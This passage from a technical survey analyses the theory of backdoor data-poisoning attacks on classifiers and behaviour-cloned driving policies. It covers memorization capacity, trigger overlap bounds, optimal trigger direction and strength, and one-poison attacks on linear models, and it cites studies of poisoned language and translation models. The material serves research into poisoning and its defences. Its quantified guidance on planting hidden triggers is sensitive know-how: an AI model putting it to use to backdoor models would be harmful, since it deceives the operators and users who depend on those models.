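with probability at least $1-\kappa$ over the draw of the training data. (Learning theory usually writes this failure probability as $\delta$, which here already stands for the trigger function.)

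### Memorization capacity

Take $k$ non-empty sets of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$, no two of which overlap. The class can memorize them on top of $h^*$ if, for each of the $2^k$ ways to assign labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ to the sets, it contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x)=b_i \;\text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\right]=1.$$

The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. To study an attack, Manoj and Blum allow only triggered sets. A triggered set consists of all inputs $\delta(x)$ where $x$ is a clean input whose correct label is not the target.

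The definition has separation built in, because it forces clean inputs to fall in each $X_i$ with probability zero.

Capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Picking one point from each memorized set gives $k$ such points. Capacity can be much smaller, though, because the classifier must also label clean inputs correctly.

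### One memorizable set is enough

By Theorem 9 of the paper, an attack exists if the class can memorize at least one triggered set. By the definition of capacity, $\mathcal H$ then contains a classifier that gives the target label on the whole triggered set and agrees with $h^*$ on clean inputs. This classifier fits the combined training data perfectly, so the learner must return a classifier with no training mistakes, though not necessarily this one.

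The returned classifier might fit the $m$ poisoned examples and still fail on other triggered inputs. To exclude this, the proof uses the fact that the poisoned examples are independent draws from the distribution of triggered inputs. A standard theorem of learning theory then guarantees, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, that every classifier in $\mathcal H$ with no mistakes on them errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs, provided that $m$ is at least of the order

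$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\kappa)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In 100 dimensions, linear classifiers (halfspaces) whose boundary passes through the origin have VC dimension 100. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the formula gives about 2,100 poisoned examples before constants. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) restates the count with VC dimension $d+1$, for boundaries that need not pass through the origin, which makes almost no difference here. The general upper bound for empirical risk minimisation, in the form Kaneko gives, multiplies the VC dimension by $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which raises the figure to about 6,100.

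The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the guarantee is the same whether 2,100 poisoned examples are mixed with 10,000 clean ones (17 percent of the data) or with 10 million (0.02 percent). This is possible because the learner can fit both groups at once. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a language model, where the number of poisoned examples mattered but their share of the data did not.

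With enough clean data, the theorem guarantees a small average error on clean inputs, which is weaker than the definition of capacity might suggest. The class contains a classifier that is exactly right on clean inputs, but the learner may return a different one that only fits the clean sample. That classifier may get different inputs wrong than an unpoisoned learner would.

The count is far too high for neural networks. If a network's VC dimension is a million, the formula gives 20 million poisoned examples, whereas Chen and colleagues needed about 50 to attack a face recognition network. Manoj and Blum point out that VC arguments do not explain how neural networks generalise. The existence part of the proof still applies to a network that fits all its training data, but showing that the network will treat new triggered inputs like the poisoned examples requires a different argument.

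The theorem also doesn't cover learners that discard suspicious examples before training, a defence that the same paper relates to robust learning.

### Unused directions

Suppose a linear policy receives $d=100$ numbers, of which ten are zero in every clean input. Let the trigger set one of these ten, $x_j$, to 1. If $|w^*\cdot x|\le R$ on clean inputs and the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the classifier

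$$\hat h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(w^*\cdot x+2R\,a^+x_j\right)$$

agrees with $h^*$ whenever $x_j=0$. On triggered inputs the added term outweighs the original one, so the output is the target label.

Each of the ten unused numbers can hold a different trigger with its own target. This remains true if the coordinates are rotated, so if clean inputs lie in an $s$-dimensional subspace and have a positive margin, the capacity is at least $d-s$. With capacity $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once, each with its own batch of poisoned examples, and $\log(1/\kappa)$ in the count becomes $\log(k/\kappa)$. The dark image corner that Gu and colleagues chose for their trigger is an example of an unused input.

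Theorem 3 extends the construction from raw inputs to any fixed list of features, such as products of pixel values. The trigger must leave the features that occur in clean data unchanged. It must also make at least one unused feature non-zero, always with the same sign.

By Theorem 5, an attacker who doesn't know which directions are unused can pick a direction at random. The part of a random unit vector that lies inside a fixed $s$-dimensional subspace has length about $\sqrt{s/d}$. When this is smaller than the margin $\lambda$, the mark leaves the right label unchanged, and most of the vector lies in unused directions. The original theorem requires $d$ to be on the order of $s\log(s/\kappa)/\lambda^2$. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) reduces this to $(s+\log(1/\kappa))/\lambda^2$. For $s=10$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the requirement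 falls from about 6,900 dimensions to about 1,500, ignoring constant factors.

### No room

Theorem 10 is the converse. If the class can't memorize any triggered set, no attack succeeds at every level of accuracy. The proof is by contradiction and starts from an attack that does. If clean inputs fell in the triggered set with positive probability, a classifier that gave the target label on nearly all of the set would get a fixed share of clean inputs wrong, so its clean error could not become arbitrarily small. The triggered set must therefore have probability zero among clean inputs. The attacked classifier gives it the target label, $h^*$ gives it the other label, and both are right on clean inputs, so the class can memorize the set, which contradicts the assumption.

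The last step has a small gap. It needs one classifier that is right on clean inputs with probability one, but the attack only yields classifiers whose clean errors shrink towards zero. Suppose clean inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, braking is right from 0 upwards, and the class consists of the rules "brake if $x\ge a$". The trigger replaces every positive input with 0, where braking is still right, and leaves the others alone. A poisoned example at 0 with the label "accelerate" forces $a$ to be slightly above 0. Every such rule gets some clean inputs wrong, so the capacity is zero. Yet the attack always works, and its clean error goes to zero as clean data accumulate. Adding the rules "brake if $x>a$" to the class raises the capacity to one and removes the discrepancy. More generally, the theorem needs an assumption that excludes such limiting cases.

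Halfspaces with a boundary through the origin can have no room for a second behaviour. Suppose the clean inputs fill a convex body of full dimension, so that every small ball in it has positive probability, and exclude points exactly on the true boundary. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is then zero. Both labels occur, so the boundary of $h^*$ runs through the interior of the body. Any other halfspace disagrees with $h^*$ on a part of positive probability in a small ball around some point on that boundary. Only $h^*$ makes no clean mistakes, and it can't give the same input two labels. The same class of halfspaces had room for ten triggers when ten inputs were always zero, so capacity depends on the data as well as the number of weights.

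With capacity zero, an attack can still work if the attacker accepts some errors on clean inputs, but its success then depends on the poisoning rate. Suppose clean inputs are uniform on a disc, and the correct action is "brake" in the upper half and "accelerate" in the lower. The trigger moves every input in the upper half onto a ray 9 degrees above the boundary, keeping its distance from the centre. To label this ray "accelerate", a halfspace has to turn its boundary by at least 9 degrees, which makes it wrong on about 5 percent of clean inputs. With 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 clean examples, turning the boundary causes about 500 training mistakes and leaving it in place causes 1,000, so the learner turns it. With 100,000 clean examples and the same 1,000 poisoned ones, turning it causes about 5,000 mistakes, so the attack fails.

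Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a case in which clean and triggered inputs always overlap. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, the trigger shifts inputs by a distance $\alpha$, and the learner minimises squared error with unlimited data. If the trigger is at right angles to the difference between the classes (after rescaling for the noise) and the poisoning rate $\rho$ is small, the success of a linear classifier's backdoor depends on $\rho\alpha^2$. Cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong for the same success. For a neuron with an added quadratic term aligned with the trigger, success depends on $\rho\alpha^4$, so the trigger need only be about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only by terms of order $\rho^2$. These results do not conflict with Manoj and Blum's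 count result, which requires a classifier that fits every example, because no classifier can do so when the clouds overlap.

### Isolated points

A policy class can have room for a second behaviour even when clean inputs fill the whole input space. In the last example of Manoj and Blum, inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the true classifier changes its label $s$ times along the interval, and the learner's class allows $d$ changes. Giving one point the opposite label takes two extra changes, one at the point and one immediately after it, so the capacity is at least $\lfloor (d-s)/2\rfloor$. For example, a car that brakes when the distance to an obstacle is below 0.3 has $s=1$, so a class that allows five changes can store at least two exceptions.

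Any single point has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so such an exception changes nothing on clean inputs. One poisoned example is enough to create it, because every classifier that fits the data must give that point the recorded label. The general count of poisoned examples is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. The example is a strained model of a real trigger, because the trigger function has to turn every braking distance into the same exact number, which amounts to replacing the input.

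### Policies with two actions

Theorem 9 applies directly to behaviour cloning of a deterministic demonstrator with two actions if the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and the learner reproduces every recorded action. A learner that maximises the log-probability of the recorded actions reproduces them when the class includes deterministic policies, because the maximum is then zero and only a policy that gives every recorded action probability one attains it.

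The theorem assumes independent examples, but successive frames of a drive resemble each other. This does not affect the result on attack success, which requires independence only among the poisoned examples, and the attacker can ensure that. The clean recordings need not be independent for this result; the learner only has to fit them. The guarantee for clean inputs does require independent states, for instance one frame from each drive, or a different proof.

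Under the bound $H\varepsilon$ from the analysis of episodes, keeping the chance of leaving the demonstrator's path below 10 percent over 200 steps requires a clean error below 0.0005 per decision. Learning the 100-dimensional halfspaces to that accuracy takes about 209,000 clean examples, ignoring constant factors. The attacker still needs about 2,100 poisoned examples, which is then 1 percent of the data.

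The impossibility result transfers less well, because it counts every change on a clean input as a mistake. If the policy only had to keep equal value, and both actions were equally good near the boundary in the disc example, the halfspace could turn without losing value. A version of Theorem 10 for equal value would need a new definition of capacity that depends on the rewards.

### More actions, random demonstrators and noisy labels

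With more than two actions, an attack still works if the class contains a policy that copies the demonstrator on clean inputs and takes $a^+$ on triggered ones. The count for attack success also carries over if we replace each policy with the binary function that records whether it takes $a^+$, and use the VC dimension of the resulting class in the formula. The converse needs a different definition of capacity, because the demonstrator may take several different actions across the triggered set. If capacity is defined as the ability to assign $a^+$ to the whole set, the old argument works, but with the same gap.

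Clean accuracy over all actions involves the graph dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that have a reference list of actions such that, for every subset of the inputs, some policy matches the list on exactly that subset. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) states that the number of examples an error-minimising learner needs is proportional to this dimension, up to a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The Natarajan dimension instead uses two reference lists that differ on every input and requires the class to contain every mixture of them. According to *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013), for a finite number $K$ of actions, either dimension determines the sample size up to a factor of order $\ln K\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For five actions and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this expression is about 4.8.

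Exact steering angles are harder to handle because the number of possible labels is unlimited. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) reports Natarajan's observation that some classes are learnable even though their graph dimension is infinite. For such a class, fitting all the training data doesn't guarantee low error on new inputs, so the half of the theorem about clean inputs would need a new proof.

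If the demonstrator sometimes brakes and sometimes coasts in the same state, no deterministic policy fits the recordings, and the proof of Theorem 9 fails at the start. Maximum likelihood gives a way round this. *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning without an attacker, proves a bound for maximum-likelihood learning when examples come from changing distributions. One can apply it to $n$ clean examples followed by $m$ triggered ones. Suppose that clean and triggered inputs never coincide, and that a finite class $\Pi$ contains the policy $\pi^+$ that copies the demonstrator on clean inputs and always takes $a^+$ on triggered ones. Then, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

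$$n\,\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\!\left[\|\hat\pi-\pi^+\|_{TV}^2\right]+m\,\mathbb E_{\text{triggered}}\!\left[\|\hat\pi-\pi^+\|_{TV}^2\right]\le 2\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\kappa}.$$

Both terms are nonnegative, so the bound also holds for the triggered term alone, and $n$ drops out. The average probability of missing the target action is at most $\sqrt{2\log(|\Pi|/\kappa)/m}$. For a class of a million policies and $\kappa=0.01$, about 14,700 poisoned examples reduce this bound to 5 percent, regardless of the amount of clean data. The count result therefore extends to random demonstrators when the policy class is finite, but infinite classes would need a further argument.

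Recording errors create the same problem for a learner that considers only deterministic policies. The usual bounds then compare its error with that of the best policy in the class, and *Multiclass Learning Approaches* (2012) gives a sample size that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the excess error. This error is averaged over all the training data, of which triggered inputs make up a fraction $\rho$, so the number of poisoned examples needed for the guarantee now depends on the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1 percent, guaranteeing 95 percent attack success requires an overall excess error below 0.0005. For dimension 100, this takes about 4.2 million poisoned examples, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 420,000 at a rate of 10 percent.

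This may only reflect a loose bound. Kaneko cites a result that randomly flipping each label with probability $\eta<1/2$ increases the required sample size by a factor of $(1-2\eta)^{-2}$, or about 1.6 at 10 percent noise, but that result concerns a single distribution. To recover a count that doesn't depend on the clean data, one would have to prove that the learner can't gain much by getting triggered examples wrong in order to fit mislabelled clean ones.

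### When the mark changes the right action

Manoj and Blum define triggers that change the correct label on a small share of clean inputs, but they prove their results only for triggers that never change it. This is a substantial restriction in control tasks, because a physical trigger can also be an obstacle. For example, a traffic cone in the road, unlike a sticker on a sign, changes what a driver should do.

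Without the assumption, the existence argument in Theorem 9 still holds, since it requires only a policy in the class that behaves as the attacker wants, but Theorem 10 fails. If the mark pushes every input across the true boundary, an unpoisoned halfspace already gives the target label on all triggered inputs, even when the capacity is zero. Seddik and Seddik exclude a similar case from their definition of a backdoor, where the trigger points towards the target class and works without poison. If the trigger is a cone and the target action is to swerve, one would expect a well-trained policy to show a high attack success rate.

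## Distance between clean and triggered inputs

Memorization capacity requires that clean inputs never fall in the triggered set, and noisy inputs rarely meet that condition exactly. If a car's sensor has Gaussian noise, any reading can occur with or without the trigger, so an attacker can make the overlap rare but can't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues bound the errors of a poisoned classifier in terms of this overlap. They use the bounds to work out which direction a trigger should point and how large it has to be.

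### A fixed shift

The trigger function $\delta(x)=x+\eta$ adds a fixed vector $\eta$ to the input. Of the two labels, let 1 mean "brake" and 0, the target, mean "accelerate". The attacker poisons examples of both labels, so some poisoned examples already had label 0.

The learner estimates the probability of braking at each input. Its risk is the average loss between this estimate and the correct value, which is the demonstrator's probability on clean inputs and zero on triggered ones.

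The theorems assume that within each class, the density of clean inputs never rises along any straight line away from the class mean. Gaussian data satisfy this assumption. Data from a demonstrator who brakes for both stop signs and parked cars may not, because the braking inputs can form two clusters with a gap at their mean. The proofs of the risk bounds do not use the assumption, but it matters for the claim that a longer trigger always makes the bounds smaller.

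The loss $\ell$ must satisfy

$$|\ell(x,y)-\ell(x,z)|\le C|y-z|^{\alpha}, \qquad \ell(x,y)\ge C_\beta|x-y|^{\beta},$$

with $0<\alpha\le1\le\beta$, and the first condition must also hold with the arguments swapped. The absolute difference $|x-y|$ satisfies both with every constant equal to 1. With two actions, it is also the total variation distance between the policies, so the bounds feed directly into the earlier analysis of episodes.

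### The upper bounds

Let $h$ be the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. (If the classes differ, take the larger probability.) Let $R_{\text{mix}}$ be the learner's risk on the poisoned training distribution, measured against the ideal policy for that mixture. Theorem 1 gives

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{1-\rho}+C\left(\frac{h}{1-\rho}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad R_{\text{triggered}}\le\frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{\rho}+C\left(\frac{h}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

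The terms with $R_{\text{mix}}$ are ordinary estimation error, which more data usually reduces. In the worst case, all of this error falls on triggered inputs, and their average error is then large because they make up only a share $\rho$ of the training distribution. If $R_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.001 and $\rho$ is 1 percent, these terms are about 0.001 for clean inputs and 0.1 for triggered ones.

The terms with $h$ are the cost of overlap, and they remain even with unlimited data. To derive them, the proof compares the demonstrator with the mixture policy that an unrestricted learner would reach. It splits the input space at half the trigger's length from the braking mean. Few clean braking inputs lie beyond the split, and few triggered inputs lie before it. The quarter in the definition of $h$ leaves room for the two classes to have different means. For the same reason, the trigger must be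 at least four times as long as the distance between the means in its own direction. (The theorem states this with a signed distance, but the proof needs the absolute value.)

The proof also shows that, for the ideal mixture policy, the average probability of missing the target action on triggered inputs is exactly $(1-\rho)/\rho$ times the average change on clean inputs. When the poisoning rate $\rho$ is 1 percent, this factor is 99, so overlap between clean and triggered inputs reduces the attack's success far more than it changes the policy on clean inputs.

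### A trigger 12 standard deviations long

Suppose the data are Gaussian and the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the classes and 12 standard deviations long. A quarter of that length is 3 standard deviations, so $h$ is 0.0027. With the absolute loss and $\rho=1\%$, the overlap term is about 0.003 on clean inputs but 0.27 on triggered ones. If the trigger is 16 standard deviations long, the term on triggered inputs falls to about 0.006.

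Most of the 0.27 comes from a simplification at the end of the proof. The line before it bounds the overlap on triggered inputs by

$$C\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}\left[\lambda h_1+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,h\right]^{\alpha},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of clean inputs labelled "brake" and $h_1$ is the probability that such an input lies at least half the trigger's length from its mean. Half of 12 is 6 standard deviations, where the tail is about two in a billion, so the whole expression is about 0.003. The corresponding clean term is about 0.00003. Over an episode of 200 steps, the stated theorem allows overlap to contribute 0.55 to the bound on the chance of divergence, and the sharper line only 0.005.

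The actual overlap is smaller still. If the demonstrator always brakes on these inputs, a policy that is trained on unlimited data and always chooses the most probable action switches to accelerating where poisoned examples start to outnumber clean ones. That point is 6.4 standard deviations from the clean mean and 5.6 from the triggered mean, so the attack fails on about one triggered input in 100 million. Even with a trigger of 6 standard deviations, it fails on only 1.3 percent.

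### A cost that no amount of data removes

Theorem 2 bounds the risks from below. Let $g$ be the smallest density of shifted braking inputs within a fixed small distance of the clean braking mean. It measures how often the trigger lands an input in the middle of the clean data. If the trigger is longer than twice that distance,

$$R_{\text{clean}}\ge C_1(\rho g)^{\beta}-C_2R_{\text{mix}}^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{triggered}}\ge C_1\bigl((1-\rho)g\bigr)^{\beta}-C_2R_{\text{mix}}^{\alpha/\beta}.$$

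As the learner fits the poisoned distribution better, $R_{\text{mix}}$ goes to zero and the terms with $g$ remain. A learner that reproduces the training distribution therefore makes errors on both clean and triggered inputs if the two overlap at all. It could avoid the errors on clean inputs by ignoring the poisoned examples, but then its $R_{\text{mix}}$ would not go to zero.

Wang and colleagues call their bounds tight, but the bounds are tight only in how fast the trigger has to grow with the data. For the 12-standard-deviation trigger, $g$ is below $10^{-30}$, while the upper bound on the triggered overlap is 0.27.

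### Direction and length for Gaussian data

For Gaussian classes with a common covariance matrix, Theorem 3 implies that the best direction in which to shift inputs is the one where the clean data vary least. A shift of fixed length spans more standard deviations in that direction, so the shifted inputs land where clean ones are rarer.

The theorem states that this direction minimises both risks, but the proof only shows that it minimises the bounds, and another direction can give a lower risk. Suppose the classes differ only in the lowest-variance direction, with means 10 standard deviations apart, and the trigger is as long as the distance between the means. If the trigger points from the accelerating inputs towards the braking ones, it moves the accelerating inputs on top of the braking ones. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the policy brakes there, so the attack fails on about half of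 all triggered inputs if the classes are equally common. A trigger of the same length at right angles to the class difference, in a direction with a 10 percent larger standard deviation, would fail on fewer than one in 30,000.

The length requirement comes from the definition of success, which compares both risks with the risk of a model trained on $n$ clean examples. If that ordinary risk falls like $n^{-\gamma}$, the overlap has to fall at least as fast. Gaussian tails shrink like the exponential of minus the squared distance, so the squared length of the trigger has to grow like $\ln n$. With $\sigma^2$ for the smallest variance and squared error as the loss, the proof gives success for

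$$\|\eta\|^2\ge 32\,\gamma\sigma^2\ln n$$

and failure when $\|\eta\|^2$ stays below $2\gamma\sigma^2\ln n$ by a constant factor. At $\gamma=1/2$ and $n=10{,}000$, these limits are 12.1 and 3.0 standard deviations. For a trigger at right angles to the class difference, one can calculate the overlap directly. It shrinks roughly like $e^{-\|\eta\|^2/8\sigma^2}$, which puts the threshold near 6.1 standard deviations. A hundred times more data raises all three figures by only 22 percent.

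An attack below the threshold can still work on almost all triggered inputs. With unlimited data, a trigger of 8 standard deviations fails on only about 0.03 percent of triggered inputs at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. It still counts as unsuccessful because the ordinary risk eventually falls far below the error caused by the overlap between clean and triggered inputs.

### Directions that the clean data never use

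If all clean inputs of both classes have the same value in some direction, a shift of any positive size in that direction completely separates triggered inputs from clean ones, so $h$ and $g$ are both zero. By Theorem 4, every such trigger succeeds, however short. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why triggers that people can't see can work. Manoj and Blum's unused directions serve the same purpose, but Theorem 4 doesn't require the learner to fit every training example.

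The theorem instead requires that poisoning not slow the rate of learning, meaning that $R_{\text{mix}}$ must shrink as fast as the risk of a model trained on clean data. Wang and colleagues argue that this nearly always holds, since both learning problems usually involve the same class of smooth functions. But the assumption covers only the rate, and a very short trigger can make the constant factor very large, because the policy has to switch from braking to accelerating within the trigger's length.

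Consider a learner that looks at the five training examples nearest to an input and takes the most common label. Clean inputs are spread evenly over a flat unit square, and the trigger lifts them off it by 0.01. No clean example is closer than 0.01 to a triggered input, but the poisoned examples are sparse. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, it takes about 1.6 million training examples to expect five poisoned ones within that distance. With a lift of 0.1, it takes about 16,000 to expect five within 0.1. Both triggers are successful by the theorem's definition, but with 100,000 examples the learner would mostly brake on inputs with the 0.01 lift.

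The ordinary rate can itself be too slow to be useful. For such learners, Wang and colleagues give $n^{-2/(p+2)}$ as typical under squared error when the input has $p$ numbers and the target function doesn't change too steeply. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has $p=3{,}072$, so at 50,000 examples the rate is still 0.993. They also allow the input to be a network's internal features instead of raw pixels, which can make $p$ much smaller, but the trigger must then shift those features by a fixed amount.

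### What the definition of success leaves open

The definition of success allows the poisoned risk to exceed the ordinary risk by any constant factor, and in Theorem 1 that factor is $1/\rho$ for triggered inputs. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent and an ordinary risk of 0.02, the bound is 2 before any overlap is counted, which rules nothing out because an absolute error between probabilities can't exceed 1. An attack can therefore satisfy the definition even if the theorem doesn't guarantee a single triggered acceleration at a real learner's sample size.

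The poisoning rate also has to stay fixed, so if the amount of clean data grows tenfold, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues conjecture that whether an attack still works as the rate approaches zero depends on the clean distribution and the learning algorithm. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* studies attacks at vanishing rates for particular learners.

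### Policies that output a distribution over actions

Many policies choose among more than two actions or output a probability distribution, for example over steering angles. Theorem 5 extends the result for unused directions to models that learn the distribution of an output $Y$ given an input $X$. The attacker pairs triggered inputs with outputs drawn from any chosen distribution, which can put all its weight on one target action or spread it over many. The loss compares the two conditional densities at each possible output and averages over outputs.

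The proof uses the same fact as the mixture formula, that the ideal poisoned model matches the ideal clean one on clean inputs when clean and triggered inputs don't overlap. The remaining error is estimation error, again with factors of $1/(1-\rho)$ and $1/\rho$.

For behaviour cloning, this result covers demonstrators who act at random, unlike the argument from perfectly fitted labels. But it has no counterpart to the Gaussian bounds, so it does not quantify the effect of partial overlap. It also requires conditional distributions with densities relative to one fixed measure. A demonstrator who uses exactly one steering angle in each state, with the angle varying smoothly between states, has no such densities unless one adds noise. A small average error between densities also does not guarantee that a car stays on the road over a long episode, for the reasons that Simchowitz and colleagues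 give.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two generative models. They trained an image generator on handwritten digits and added a class label, "10", paired with pictures of sevens carrying a square patch. The generator produced the patched sevens for the new label and normal digits for the old ones, with a mean squared error below 0.01 in both cases. A translation model produced the chosen output word in more than 96 percent of cases when the input contained the trigger word "Brunson", while a standard score of translation quality fell by 0.3 percent. Both experiments test the easy case, because a new label and a word that normal text rarely contains are almost perfectly separated from clean inputs.

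### Experiments with patches and Gaussian clouds

The paper's synthetic experiment uses two Gaussian clouds in the plane whose means are 6 apart. Each cloud has variance 3 along the line between the means and 0.5 perpendicular to it. The training set has only 100 examples, 20 percent of them poisoned on average, and the learner predicts from a weighted average of nearby labels. Over 20 repetitions, longer triggers reduced the errors on both clean and triggered inputs. The trigger's direction mainly affected the error on triggered inputs, which was smallest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the means.

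That direction also has the lowest variance, so the experiment can't show which of the two properties helps. It also doesn't test the size of the bounds. Only the right-angled triggers meet the length condition required by the proof of Theorem 1. For the longest of them, the overlap term on triggered inputs is 0.38, so the theorem would allow a high error rate even for a perfect learner.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with 5 percent of the data poisoned. The trigger was a square patch in the lower right corner of the image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

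| Pixel value of the patch | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy on clean images | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, attack success | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, attack success | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Brighter patches generally did better on both measures, as the theory predicts, but overlap between clean and triggered inputs can't be the main reason on MNIST. The corner of these images is almost always black, so even a pixel value of 1 separates clean from triggered images, and the attack should succeed under Theorem 4. The mixture formula also limits the damage from overlap to about 5 percent of clean inputs at this poisoning rate, but clean accuracy was 17 points lower with the faintest patch than with the brightest. The loss must come mostly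 from how a network learns a faint distinction from limited data, an effect that appears in the theorems only through their constants.

As expected, attack success rose with the poisoning rate. With a patch of pixel value 5 on MNIST, it was 41 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent, 92 percent at 1 percent and 98 percent at 5 percent. Clean accuracy stayed at 98 percent even when half the data were poisoned, but fell to 42 percent when 99 percent of the data were poisoned.

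The claim about direction was tested by comparing four known attacks on CIFAR-10. Three of them, all more sophisticated than a plain patch, changed low-variance dimensions more than high-variance ones when each change was divided by the dimension's standard deviation. This is weak evidence, because dividing by a small standard deviation makes a change look large. A trigger that altered every dimension by the same amount would show the same pattern.

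### Learners that react locally

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned examples barely changes predictions at the original data points, provided that the two groups are far apart. They derive this from kernel methods, which base a prediction on similarity to the training examples, so distant poisoned examples have almost no influence. With a Gaussian kernel, an example five bandwidths away has about four millionths of the weight of one at the input itself.

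For deep networks this remains a hypothesis, which Xian and colleagues support with experiments on image data. A network's weights affect its output on every input, as a linear policy's do. In the earlier disc example, fitting the poisoned ray caused new errors on clean inputs far from it. Distance is enough only if the learner can change its output locally or can use an input direction that the clean data leaves unused.

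### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

Later work replaces the unspecified constants with exact formulas for linear learners. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, study regression on pure Gaussian noise with labels of $\pm1$ that are unrelated to the inputs. The number of inputs $p$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together, with $p/n$ tending to a constant $c$ below 1. With a trigger of $t$ standard deviations and a vanishing penalty on large weights, the average output on triggered inputs tends to

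$$\frac{2\rho t^2}{1+\rho t^2},$$

where a positive output means the target label. The spread around this average is close to $\sqrt{c/(1-c)}$ at low poisoning rates. At $\rho=1\%$ and ten examples per input number, a trigger of 3 standard deviations raises attack success from 50 to about 69 percent, and one of 10 standard deviations raises it to more than 99 percent. With only two examples per input number, the longer trigger reaches just 84 percent. The same separation can therefore give quite different results, depending on how much data the learner has for each weight.

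In this model, as in that of Wang and colleagues, the trigger has the same strength in training and in use. An attacker may not have that luxury. The sticker in the training frames can be as bright as the attacker likes, but the one at the junction may be small or faded. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fix the strength in use and vary only the strength $t$ in training. Their data consist of two Gaussian classes, and the attacker poisons only examples from the non-target class. For squared error, the weight that the learner puts on the trigger's direction has the form

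$$\frac{At}{B+Dt^2},$$

with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $D$. It rises, peaks and then declines towards zero. The learner needs only a small weight to fit examples with a very strong trigger, and a small weight has little effect on an input with a weak one. If the penalty on large weights is slight and the poisoning rate is low, their formula puts the peak at about $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations, which is 10 at a rate of 1 percent and 4.5 at 5 percent.

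This is consistent with the advice that longer triggers are better. If the strength in use grows with $t$, then by the same formulas the average output on triggered inputs rises steadily towards the target label's value.

Flynn and colleagues also prove that for squared error, a trigger along the lowest-variance direction gets the largest weight. They assume that the trigger is nearly orthogonal to the class difference and to the vectors obtained by repeatedly multiplying that difference by the covariance matrix. This assumption excludes the counterexample to Theorem 3, in which the classes differed along the lowest-variance direction.

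Clean accuracy rises with the training strength, because strongly marked examples are easy to fit and distort the rest of the classifier less. The size of this effect depends on $p/n$. With few examples per weight, random estimation error adds noise to the classifier's output, and this noise matters more when poisoning weakens the real signal. Flynn and colleagues calculate that on two classes of CIFAR-10, with about three examples per weight, this error accounts for a fifth of the variance in a linear classifier's output. An analysis that assumes unlimited data for a fixed number of inputs omits this error. In their experiments with a ResNet on the same two classes, at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, clean accuracy again rose with the training strength, while attack success peaked and then fell.

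## Linear policies and networks poisoned by a single example

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the training set, if the attacker can make that example's input vector long enough.

### One long example

Their first learner is a linear classifier that returns the sign of $f\cdot x$. It chooses the weights $f$ to minimise

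$$\tfrac12\|f\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\;1-y_i\,f\cdot x_i),$$

where each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $C$ sets how much errors count relative to large weights. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one example $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, with label $+1$. This example consists of the mark alone, like a sticker without a stop sign. Mark and clean input only meet when the policy is in use, where the trigger function adds a multiple of $x_p$ to the input.

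The proof of Theorem 1 is short. Suppose the trained weights gave $f\cdot x_p<1$, and shift $f$ slightly towards $x_p$. Per unit of shift, the loss on the poisoned example falls by $Cr^2$ and the penalty on large weights rises by less than 1. The clean losses together rise by at most $Cn\tau Rr$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples, $R$ the length of the longest one, and $\tau$ the largest absolute cosine between $x_p$ and any of them. If

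$$r^2 > n\tau R\,r + \frac1C,$$

the shift lowers the total, so $f$ was not the minimum after all. The trained weights must therefore satisfy $f\cdot x_p\ge 1$. If outputs on clean inputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, adding $B x_p$ to any clean input raises its output to at least 0.

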